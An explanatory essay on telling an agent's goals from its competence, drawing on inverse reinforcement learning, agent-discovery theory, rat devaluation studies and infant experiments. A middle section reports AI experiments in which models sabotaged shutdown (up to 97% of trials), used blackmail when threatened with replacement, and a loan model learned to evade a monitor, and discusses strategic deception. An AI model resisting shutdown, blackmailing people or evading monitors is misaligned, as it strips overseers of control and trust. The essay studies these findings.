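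Knowing what kind of limitation an agent has may not be enough to determine how competent it is. In a comment on *Focus*, one of the researchers behind the 2020 program distinguished how much an agent searches from how well it judges which situations are promising, and compared the two roughly to effort and competence. A skilled agent that hardly searches and an unskilled one that searches for a long time may find the same plan. An observer who sees only the plan can identify the goal correctly without knowing whether the agent was lazy or unskilled.

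The agents in these tests knew which gem was which. Suppose an agent plans well and wants the yellow gem, but mistakes blue for yellow. It will go to the blue gem, and an observer who assumes that only limited planning causes mistakes will conclude that it wanted blue. If the observer also allows for errors about colour, the same path fits both an agent that wants the blue gem and one that wants the yellow gem but mistakes blue for yellow.

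## Does changing the environment break the circle?

The agent at the two doors goes right 80% of the time when the coin is on the right. An observer who only watches can't tell whether it is going to the coin or simply going right, because the coin has always been on the right. Moving the coin to the left shows which it is doing. An agent that follows the coin will now go left 80% of the time, while one that favours the right-hand room will still go right 80% of the time.

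The swap doesn't show whether an agent that follows the coin wants it. The coin-seeker with β ≈ 1.39 and the coin-avoider with β ≈ −1.39 will both go left 80% of the time. Other changes to the coin don't help, because β multiplied by the coin's value is the same for both agents in every case. If the observer removes the coin, both agents will choose each door half the time. If the observer doubles it, so that it is worth 2 to the coin-seeker and −2 to the coin-avoider, both will go to it about 94% of the time.

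An agent that keeps going right may still want the coin. It may have a habit of turning right that it can't override, or it may not have noticed that the coin has moved. These are the shares of right turns to expect from four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | No coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin, β ≈ 1.39 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Wants to avoid the coin, β ≈ −1.39 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
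| Prefers the right-hand room | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wants the coin but turns right from habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A different test, with one new door straight ahead and another behind, might separate the habit from the preference for the right-hand room. An agent whose habit concerns only right turns could now fetch the coin, whereas an agent that cares only about the right-hand room would ignore it. But if the agent ignores the coin at the new doors too, it may have some other habit. Eventually the observer has to assume that an agent able to fetch the coin in the old layout can also notice it and fetch it in the new one. Without that assumption about competence, the agent's failure to follow the coin doesn't show what it wants.

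### Finding a reward by choosing the environments

If the agent always behaves optimally, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. Suppose the agent lives in a building with 16 rooms, each of which gives it some unknown reward. The experimenter works in two stages:

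1. **Find the best and worst rooms.** Put the rooms in pairs, and let the agent either stay in its room or move to the other one in the pair. An optimal agent chooses the better room. The experimenter can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best room, and four experiments find it. Four more find the worst.
2. **Place the other rooms between them.** Call the worst room 0 and the best room 1. In every other room, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that sends it to the best room or the worst. If it stays when the gamble offers a 50% chance of the best room, its room is worth at least 0.5. The experimenter then tries 75%, and so on. Seven experiments narrow each room's value to a range of 1/128.

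That makes 15 experiments. A building with 1,000 rooms would need only 27, because the number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of rooms.

Amin and Singh argue that the two remaining ambiguities don't matter much. First, adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what the agent would do in any environment. Second, no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, because any behaviour is optimal for such an agent.

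Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only put up walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. For the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square was more than 5 points. Amin and Singh report that choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the true one.

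All of this depends on the agent being optimal in every environment. If it instead reliably chooses what it values least, the procedure will still return a reward, but an inverted one, with the best room at 0, the worst at 1, and a room worth 0.3 at 0.7. The agent's choices will be consistent with one another, so the experimenter won't be able to detect the error from the results.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Amin and Singh's result and point out a further ambiguity that arises when the agent may be irrational. They consider this ambiguity worse, because observing the agent in many tasks doesn't necessarily resolve it. A new environment only adds more situations, and an unrestricted planner and its negated counterpart can both account for the agent's behaviour in those too.

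The experimenter probably doesn't need the agent to be fully optimal. If the agent chooses the better of two options more often than the worse, the experimenter could repeat each choice many times and go by the majority. But the agent must be at least this competent in every environment the experimenter builds. If the agent systematically misjudges gambles, for example, the second stage will give wrong values for the rooms even if the first stage was right.

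### Would the agent act differently in a different world?

An experimenter can also change the environment to find out whether a system has a goal at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method that considers only what a system actually does, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

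Their main example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

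and if it steps left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore step right.

The experimenter can now change the environment and give the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start stepping left. It should also step left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides opposite to its step 75% of the time, because stepping left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that merely likes stepping right would keep doing so in both cases.

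The method can also show whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, perhaps by handing out cheese at random, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. If it still adapts, it cares about its position for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can't separate these two cases.

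The test shows what the mouse responds to, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. A mouse that dislikes cheese would step left at first and step right once the cheese was usually on the left. Its policy would change whenever the policy of a mouse that likes cheese did, so the procedure would identify the cheese as mattering to both. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose the best policy for their goals under every intervention, which lets an observer infer from the direction of the change which mouse likes cheese and which doesn't.

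A mouse that never changes its policy is also hard to interpret. If it keeps stepping right, it may have no interest in cheese, or it may learn slowly and need another hundred trials. Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to make each change in a way that lets the agent respond to it. The experimenter can run more trials, but has to decide when to stop.

The result also depends on how the observer describes the system. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a learning program with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. These are two agents in a detailed description, where the actor aims to follow the critic's advice and the critic aims to predict accurately, but they form a single agent that aims at reward in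 a coarser one. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure was inspired by this work, object that the procedure relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness that governs it. *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model of the mouse with or without separate mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in one version but not the other. They also note that the method is theoretical and not yet usable in practice.

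### Testing a policy and testing the process that made it

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room gets cold, so by the definition in *Discovering Agents* the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

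They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is usually fixed and can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed world would produce a different policy. So on their account, the agent is the training process together with the policy it produces, and the fixed policy alone generally isn't an agent.

An observer can therefore change the environment in two ways and get different answers. Suppose the agent at the two doors is a program that was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always on the right. If the observer moves the coin to the left after training and the program still goes right, the *fixed policy* doesn't follow the coin. If the observer retrains the program with the coin on the left, it will learn to go left, because the *training process* reinforces whatever leads to the coin.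 These results don't conflict, but retraining mostly confirms what the designers already knew, since they chose the reward, and it reveals little about what the old policy was aimed at.

Confusing the two tests makes it easy to credit a policy with its designers' goal, for example by taking a retrained CoinRun agent's success as evidence that the earlier agent's goal was to get coins. The opposite mistake is to treat a fixed policy's failure to adapt as evidence that it has no goal, when it may have no way to learn.

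### What an observer can predict when the goal is known

Even an agent that pursues a known goal without mistakes can be hard to predict in a new environment, because its choices depend on how it thinks the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calculates how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best for its goal and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it knows what each of its decisions leads to in the environment where the observer has watched it.

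The paper's example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients get well, and doctors now want to use the program for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure at a particular level. In the data, 40% of patients have that level naturally. All of these patients get well with A, and half get well with B.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. The program may believe that A would cure none of them and B all of them, and so expect A to cure 40% of all patients and B to cure 20% + 60% = 80%. Or it may believe the opposite and expect A to cure 100% and B 20%. It could therefore expect A's cure rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below B's to 80 points above it, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

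The observer can rule out a decision if the new environment is similar enough to the old one. Suppose 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally, and A still cured all of these and B half. Even if the program believed that A cures none of the other patients and B cures all of them, it would expect A to cure 90% of all patients and B to cure 45% + 10% = 55%, so it would have to choose A. Watching the agent in more environments can rule out more decisions. But if the observer knows only that the new environment is different, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

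Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the program's beliefs about the patients in the data may be slightly wrong, the range in one calculation becomes −55 to +88 points. If the program has learned its own standard of health, one that agrees with the doctors' test in at least 90% of cases where the test shows a patient is well, the range becomes −64 to +82. If the observer knows nothing about how the program's standard relates to the doctors', the range is −100 to +100, and the observer can't predict anything from the program's behaviour.

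These results measure the loss from not knowing the goal, but they also show that knowing the goal isn't enough. An observer who sees the program choose B for the new patients may conclude that it no longer aims to improve their health, when its goal hasn't changed and it believes that B works better at the new blood pressure.

### Models that resisted shutdown

A language model usually has a fixed policy during use, but it can read about a change in its situation. Experimenters can therefore change its environment by changing its instructions. In 2025, researchers used this approach in a dispute over whether some models had shown a goal of staying alive.

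The dispute began when Palisade Research published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. In its experiments, a model working through a series of maths problems received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it. Palisade presented this as an instance of an old prediction that AI systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown in order to achieve the objectives people gave them.

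A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, because it wants to finish the maths, or because it has misunderstood what the user wants. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the experiment. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went along with the shutdown immediately.

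| What they told the model | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

They also tried the last three versions on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and found no resistance in 500 runs of each. They conclude that the resistance came from conflicting instructions. The user had asked the model both to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without making clear which mattered more.

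The run in which the shutdown comes after the maths is especially informative because it gives the model no new instruction about priorities. A model that strongly valued its survival should have resisted in that run too, since it would lose just as much by shutting down. Such a model should also have resisted more when threatened with a wipe, but resistance didn't increase.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it sometimes misunderstood the situation. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, that figure was 89%, although there were fewer such runs. (Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.)

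In the comments on the post, one reader argued that the instructions hadn't been very ambiguous. If somebody tells you to take a maths quiz and to let them have your pen if they come for it, you don't hide the pen. A co-author of the post replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If you reach for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, you may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

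Another commenter objected that an AI system doesn't need to value survival for its own sake to resist shutdown, because staying on is useful for almost any task. On this view, the model saw that shutdown would stop it from finishing but didn't consider this important enough to override a clear instruction. The author accepted that the model may have reasoned this way about the particular task, but he saw no additional evidence in the experiment of a general tendency to preserve itself. Much of their disagreement was about how worrying task-specific resistance to shutdown is. The author thought it much less dangerous if a sentence in the instructions can switch it off, while the commenter doubted that people could anticipate every case where such a sentence would be needed.

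The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because Palisade had written about resistance in the service of a task, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results count mainly against survival as an end in itself. Those results leave open whether the model's goal was to finish the maths or to do what the user asked, in which case it misjudged the request.

Clearer instructions can't settle this, because they would make either kind of model more compliant. They tell a confused but obedient model what the user wants, and they give a model intent on its task a stronger reason to abandon it. A thousand compliant runs also don't show that resistance never occurs. A model with a 0.1% chance of resisting on each run would have a 37% chance of complying in all 1,000. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified setting, and that their results don't rule out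 a mild preference for survival.

Palisade had also tested clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their setting, it was less effective than their own. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording, which makes the setting poorly suited to detecting a weak drive to survive.

Palisade later found this resistance in more than a few models, sometimes even when they were explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96 to 98) despite that instruction. The models differed greatly and, surprisingly, were less likely to obey the instruction when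 it was in the *system prompt*, the general instructions that come before the user's message.

Occasional confusion is unlikely to explain a rate of 97%. But a model could misread its situation in the same way every time, so consistency doesn't show that it understood the instruction and chose to disregard it. The paper describes the models as acting to complete their task, and the results can be explained without a drive to survive.

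Removing the conflict between goals doesn't always stop the behaviour. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models used blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement supposedly shared their priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. An experimenter can remove a stated goal from the instructions, but not any goals or misunderstandings the model already has.

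### Lies, roles and changed beliefs

Changing a prompt is less precise than moving a coin, because a few sentences may change what a model believes, what it thinks the user wants and what role it thinks it is playing, all at once. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem for *strategic deception*, the systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labeling a statement as strategic deception requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best, and that current language models' beliefs and goals may be underdetermined. They consider the difficulty especially great in simple conversations.

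Suppose a model ordinarily says that a certain investment fund lost money last year. A prompt then gives it the role of a salesman and states that the fund made a profit. When a customer asks, the model repeats the prompt's claim. It may be lying to make a sale, playing a character in what it takes to be a fiction, or honestly reporting what it now believes because of the prompt. Smith and colleagues show that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and they think it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as deception.

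The customer can't resolve the matter by asking the model whether it has just lied. A liar will deny it to protect the sale, an actor to stay in character, and an honest believer because it hasn't lied. In a text-only conversation, the customer can observe only the model's words. If the model could invest its own money, the customer could see whether it bought the fund, though even the purchase might be part of the role.

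Even when we know a model's beliefs, it may have no goal of deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest looking at what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it goes on whining, this points to a learned reflex. If it stops, it still may not have thought about the owner's beliefs, because it could have learned that whining doesn't work on an owner who frowns.

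A program trained to assess loan applications presents the same choice. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely to be a reflex than a plan to conceal, because the training was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation. They recommend putting models into closely related situations, changing what they appear to believe and measuring how their actions change.

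An experimenter could, for example, tell the loan program that the monitor is off. If the program then mentions nationality openly, it was probably avoiding the subject because of the monitor. If it still doesn't mention it, it may be following a reflex, or it may be concealing its reasons because it doesn't believe the message. To decide between these explanations, the experimenter has to assume that the program understood the message, believed it and was able to act on it. Moving the coin to the left-hand door depends on the same assumption. An agent that still goes right may not want the coin, or may be unable to break its habit. An agent that follows the coin may want it, or may be trying to avoid it and failing.

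## How do experiments on animals and children tell unwilling from unable?

The observer at the two doors can move, remove or double the coin, but can't change whether the agent likes coins. Experimenters can come close to changing what an animal likes. If they make a rat ill after it eats a food it used to seek, the rat will come to refuse that food. A rat that has been working to get the food should then stop working.

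Work on animals usually describes the circle in terms of belief. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett says in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that ignores a lever may not want the food, or may not know that the lever delivers it. Psychologists try to change either the animal's desire or its belief while leaving the other alone.

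### Spoiling the reward

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*, and Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, provided an early version with hungry rats:

1. **Training.** Each rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. The other kind arrives free, whatever the rat does.
2. **Devaluation.** The experimenters take the lever away. They let the rat eat one of the two foods and then make it feel sick, and they repeat this until it refuses that food.
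3. **Test.** The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenters count the presses.

Rats pressed a lever less if they had learned to dislike the food they used to earn with it than if they had learned to dislike the food they got free. Both groups had practised on the same lever and both had been ill, so neither a lack of skill nor the general effects of illness explains the difference. The design keeps motor skill constant and changes only the value of the food that pressing earned.

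The final step has to leave out the food, because a rat that had been pressing with no thought of food could otherwise learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty, and slow down for that reason. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), one group of rats learned to avoid sucrose pellets and another did not. When the researchers tested them without pellets, the groups pressed about equally, and both still favoured the lever that the current signal called for. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A test with food would have given the impression that the rats had been pressing to get sucrose all along.

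After enough practice, an animal can keep performing an action even when it no longer values the outcome. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food was devalued, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a *habit*. This is a problem for anyone who infers goals from competence, because an observer who had seen only the training would probably have been more confident that the rats with 500 presses were pressing for the food.

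However, the amount of practice does not reliably indicate habit. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) describes 13 rats trained on a schedule where the lever's appearance signaled each trial. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within a few more. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) describes rats whose pressing was insensitive to devaluation from the start. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people.

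A single animal's pressing can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. The lecture notes *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson recalling that some pressing continued after devaluation even in the early experiments, and that he and Adams guessed this remainder was habitual.

### When the rat keeps pressing

A rat that goes on pressing after devaluation may be acting from habit, or it may not yet have discovered that it no longer likes the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose and then had a single bout of illness. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test, apparently because they had to taste it to discover that they now disliked it.

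These are the results to expect from three kinds of rat after devaluation:

| Rat | Test without food | Same test, after tasting the food again | Test with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses for the food and knows it is now unpleasant | Presses less | Presses less | Presses less |
| Presses for the food but hasn't found out | No change | Presses less | Slows down as it finds out |
| Presses from habit | No change | No change | Slows down as it finds out |

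The second and third rats differ only in the middle column. But Robert Rescorla found that rats could cut back on lever-pressing without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that an action's place in the sequence leading to food mattered. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the food, and panel-pushing dropped immediately even when lever-pressing didn't. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so the lever was closer to the reward.

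To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in order, with half the rats learning the reverse order. Immediately after one session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

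An experimenter who had recorded only the first action in the first experiment might have called it a habit. The retasting result suggests that the rats were performing it for the sucrose all along, but with an outdated estimate of how good sucrose was. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward respond to a more reflexive kind of attraction. If they are right, the drop in the second action doesn't show that the rats were weighing up consequences, even though it may seem to.

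Goal-directed behavior can also look like habit when the reward has not been devalued enough. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* criticizes studies on these grounds when a signal still prompts people or animals to work for a supposedly devalued reward. In one of these studies, smokers had a cigarette before the test, yet their rate of working for more cigarettes stayed above 40%. They presumably still wanted cigarettes, and smokers know that the satisfaction soon wears off.

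### A criterion for belief and a criterion for desire

Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth, while *contingency degradation* changes whether the action affects the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive regardless of what the animal does. Animals then press less.

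Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever and in none of the others, so pressing raises the chance of a pellet by 10 percentage points. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press, pressing no longer raises the chance at all. The lever is as easy to press as before and each pellet tastes the same. The rat may also press less because it is busy eating or getting full, so a careful experimenter would check that it doesn't cut back equally on another action that earns a different food.

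Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their proposal from five years earlier that an animal's act should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on both. The *belief criterion* requires that the act depend on the animal's belief that the act causes the outcome, so it should change when the experimenter changes the causal link. The *desire criterion* requires that the act change when the outcome's value to the animal changes. *Hierarchical Action Control* reports that researchers have used the same two tests for about 20 years to define goal-directed action.

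An act can fail these tests for different reasons. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* applies the scheme to conditions such as depression and schizophrenia. It points out that a person may not learn what their actions lead to, may not value the result, or may know and value the result but be unable to combine that knowledge and value when deciding. The last case is hard to classify as either "unwilling" or "unable".

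Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to the proposal in *Cognitive Ethology and the Intentionality of Animal Behaviour* (1995). They argued that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because one can always rescue a hypothesis by changing some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example that counts against their own proposal. A researcher might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want sucrose solution, and find that they work for it just as before. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the rats weren't working for the sucrose, because thirst does change their behaviour, but only if they have previously consumed the sucrose and food pellets while thirsty.

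But Heyes and Dickinson think too much caution is worse. People readily see purpose everywhere, even in sunflowers turning to the light, so a theory that attributes beliefs and desires must include conditions for withdrawing them.

The sharpest disagreement concerns *omission schedules*, in which an animal gets food only if it refrains from doing something. In one experiment, chicks had to move away from a food bowl to get to it, but they kept running towards it. They got food about 30% of the time, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

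Heyes and Dickinson reply with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. Over 40 trials, the pigeon went through two full cycles in which it pecked without getting food until it stopped, received food because it had stopped, and then began pecking again because the food had returned. The pecking revived after trials in which the bird held back and got food, which Heyes and Dickinson call irrational. If partial success had maintained a belief that pecking worked, the pecking should have revived after trials in which the bird pecked and got food.

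That rules out Allen and Bekoff's explanation, but not a slightly different one. A pigeon that thought the food supply broke down and recovered by itself would also give up when the food stopped and start again when it returned. To exclude this second explanation, we have to assume that the bird could notice that food came only when it held back. So even calling the pigeon irrational depends on a judgement about what it could learn, as well as on the premise that it wanted the food.

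Allen and Bekoff also objected that the tests ignore an animal's natural way of life. Heyes and Dickinson answered that evolution makes many mindless responses look sensible in the conditions where they evolved, so researchers can tell them apart from reasoned ones only in unusual conditions. The researchers who moved the CoinRun coin away from the wall relied on the same idea.

Devaluation includes a separate check on what the animal likes, which the swap at the two doors lacked. The experimenters offer the rat the food and see whether it eats. But eating is behaviour too, and treating it as a sign of liking assumes that rats are competent at eating what they like. The experiment therefore can't rule out a counterpart of the coin-avoider, a rat that eats the foods it hates and also works for them. It also doesn't distinguish a rat that wants the taste of sugar from one that wants the energy,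 unless the experimenter devalues only the taste or only the energy.

### A grape withheld and a grape dropped

Other studies examine how people and animals, as observers, tell an agent's goal from its skill. The experimenter keeps the result the same and varies the apparent reason for it.

In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had a person fail to give food to chimpanzees. Sometimes the person was unwilling, for example offering the food and then pulling it back. At other times the person was willing but unable, for example because of clumsiness. The chimpanzees had no training for this and got no food in either case. With the unwilling person, they did more to get a response and left the testing station earlier than with the unable one.

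Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) ran a similar experiment with infants and toys in *Unwilling Versus Unable*. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months, but not those of 6 months, showed more impatience, by looking away or reaching, when an adult kept a toy from them on purpose than when the adult tried and failed to hand it over.

The animals and children may understand that one person doesn't want to hand over the food or toy and the other can't. They may instead have learned that a retreating hand usually means the end of a game, while a fumbling hand usually comes back with the object. Some rule about movements will always fit the results, because the two kinds of failure must look different for anyone to tell them apart. Using several kinds of refusal and several kinds of mishap makes any single rule less plausible.

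Call and Tomasello (2008) recall once concluding that chimpanzees predict others' behavior from past experience, without understanding goals or perceptions. They later changed their minds about goals, partly because of experiments like this one.

Researchers have to make the same distinction about their subjects. The 6-month-olds may have been unable to tell refusal from failure, or they may have seen the difference and not shown it by reaching or looking away. In *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, Yamamoto (2021) raises this problem for chimpanzees. He gives cases where they have the abilities needed for something humans do but don't use them in everyday life. People often conclude from such behavior that chimpanzees lack the necessary intelligence.

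### Finishing what somebody else started

Andrew Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995) tested whether children could identify a goal that they never saw anyone reach. While 18-month-olds watched, an adult tried and failed to do something with each of several objects. With a small dumbbell, for instance, the adult pulled at both ends, but one hand slipped off, so a child who only imitated the adult's movements would have let a hand slip too. When the children got the objects, they completed the intended acts about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than children who had seen neither the failed attempts nor the successful acts.

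In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made similar movements on the dumbbell and also slipped off. Children pulled the dumbbell apart far less often after watching the device than after watching a person, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the motion.

An attempt also shows a child which parts of an object matter. A child who has just seen somebody tug at both ends of a dumbbell may do the same, whatever the child thinks the adult wanted, and may succeed because the dumbbell comes apart when pulled. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested explanations of this sort in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* and concluded that they could account for much of the effect. The comparison with the machine doesn't fully rule them out, because children may pay more attention to what people handle. The evidence that infants understand failed attempts is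 stronger at 15 to 18 months than at younger ages.

### The most efficient route

Infants also seem to expect agents to reach their goals efficiently. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation of a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at a new, straight path, and researchers usually interpret longer looking as surprise. A group that had seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way showed no such difference, so a general liking for jumps doesn't explain the result.

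The lecture notes *The Motor Theory of Goal Tracking* describe the reasoning behind this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and chooses a best available means to it, while an observer starts with the means and looks for an outcome that it is a best available means of reaching. Infants could do this with rough measures of effort, such as path length or number of steps. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the agent's mind. In the road-crossing example of *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), "wanting to be on the other side" explains why someone crosses because it would justify crossing in the circumstances.

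The notes require only that acts of the same type *normally* bring about the outcome, so a failed attempt need not be a counterexample, even though a pull that slips is a poor way of separating a dumbbell. Pulling at both ends normally separates things that can be taken apart. An observer can recognise the goal despite the slip, but only by already knowing what competent performance looks like.

The principle also leaves too many possible goals. A person who pours tea into a mug also moves an elbow and displaces some air, about as efficiently as anyone could. One remedy is to count an outcome as the goal only if it is desirable and no equally desirable outcome fits the action as well, but this requires a view about what is worth wanting. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, stress the importance of context. Someone who reaches for a tap probably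 wants to turn it on if the water is off, and to turn it off or adjust it if the water is running. They argue that infants already use such information, including what a particular person prefers. Defenders of "lean" accounts think that infants succeed on related tests by learning regularities in behaviour.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21% did. The infants may have reasoned that a person with free hands must have had some purpose in using her head. But Beisert and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that the odd sight of the blanket may have distracted the infants from what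 she did with her head.

According to the notes on goal tracking, the inference works only if the agent's skill at choosing means matches the observer's skill at judging them. Suppose an agent takes a long detour around a low wall because it doesn't know it can jump. An observer who knows that it can jump will look for something on the detour that the agent might have wanted.

### Working out cost and desire together

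Older children can allow for differences in skill. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people understand each other using a *naive utility calculus*, in which they assume that an agent picks the option whose reward most exceeds its cost. The cost depends partly on the agent's competence, since climbing is harder for a poor climber than for a good one.

Suppose a cookie is on a high shelf and a cracker on a low one, and a puppet takes the cracker. By this reasoning,

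value of cracker − cost of low shelf > value of cookie − cost of high shelf

so the extra cost of climbing must be greater than the extra value of the cookie. If a child knows that the puppet values the cookie at 5 and the cracker at 2, climbing must cost it more than 3 extra, and it is probably a bad climber. If the child knows instead that climbing costs it only 1 extra, the cookie must be worth less than 1 more than the cracker, so the puppet has no great love of cookies. A child who knows neither number learns only that one is larger than the other.

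*Children's Understanding of the Costs and Rewards Underlying Rational Action* (2015), by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, reports four experiments with 96 children aged 5 and 6. The children could use agents' preferences to infer differences in their competence, and vice versa. They could also set up informative tests. For example, a test of whether a puppet that loves cookies can climb should have the cookie on the high shelf and the cracker on the low one, because even an excellent climber would stay on the ground if the cookie were on the low shelf.

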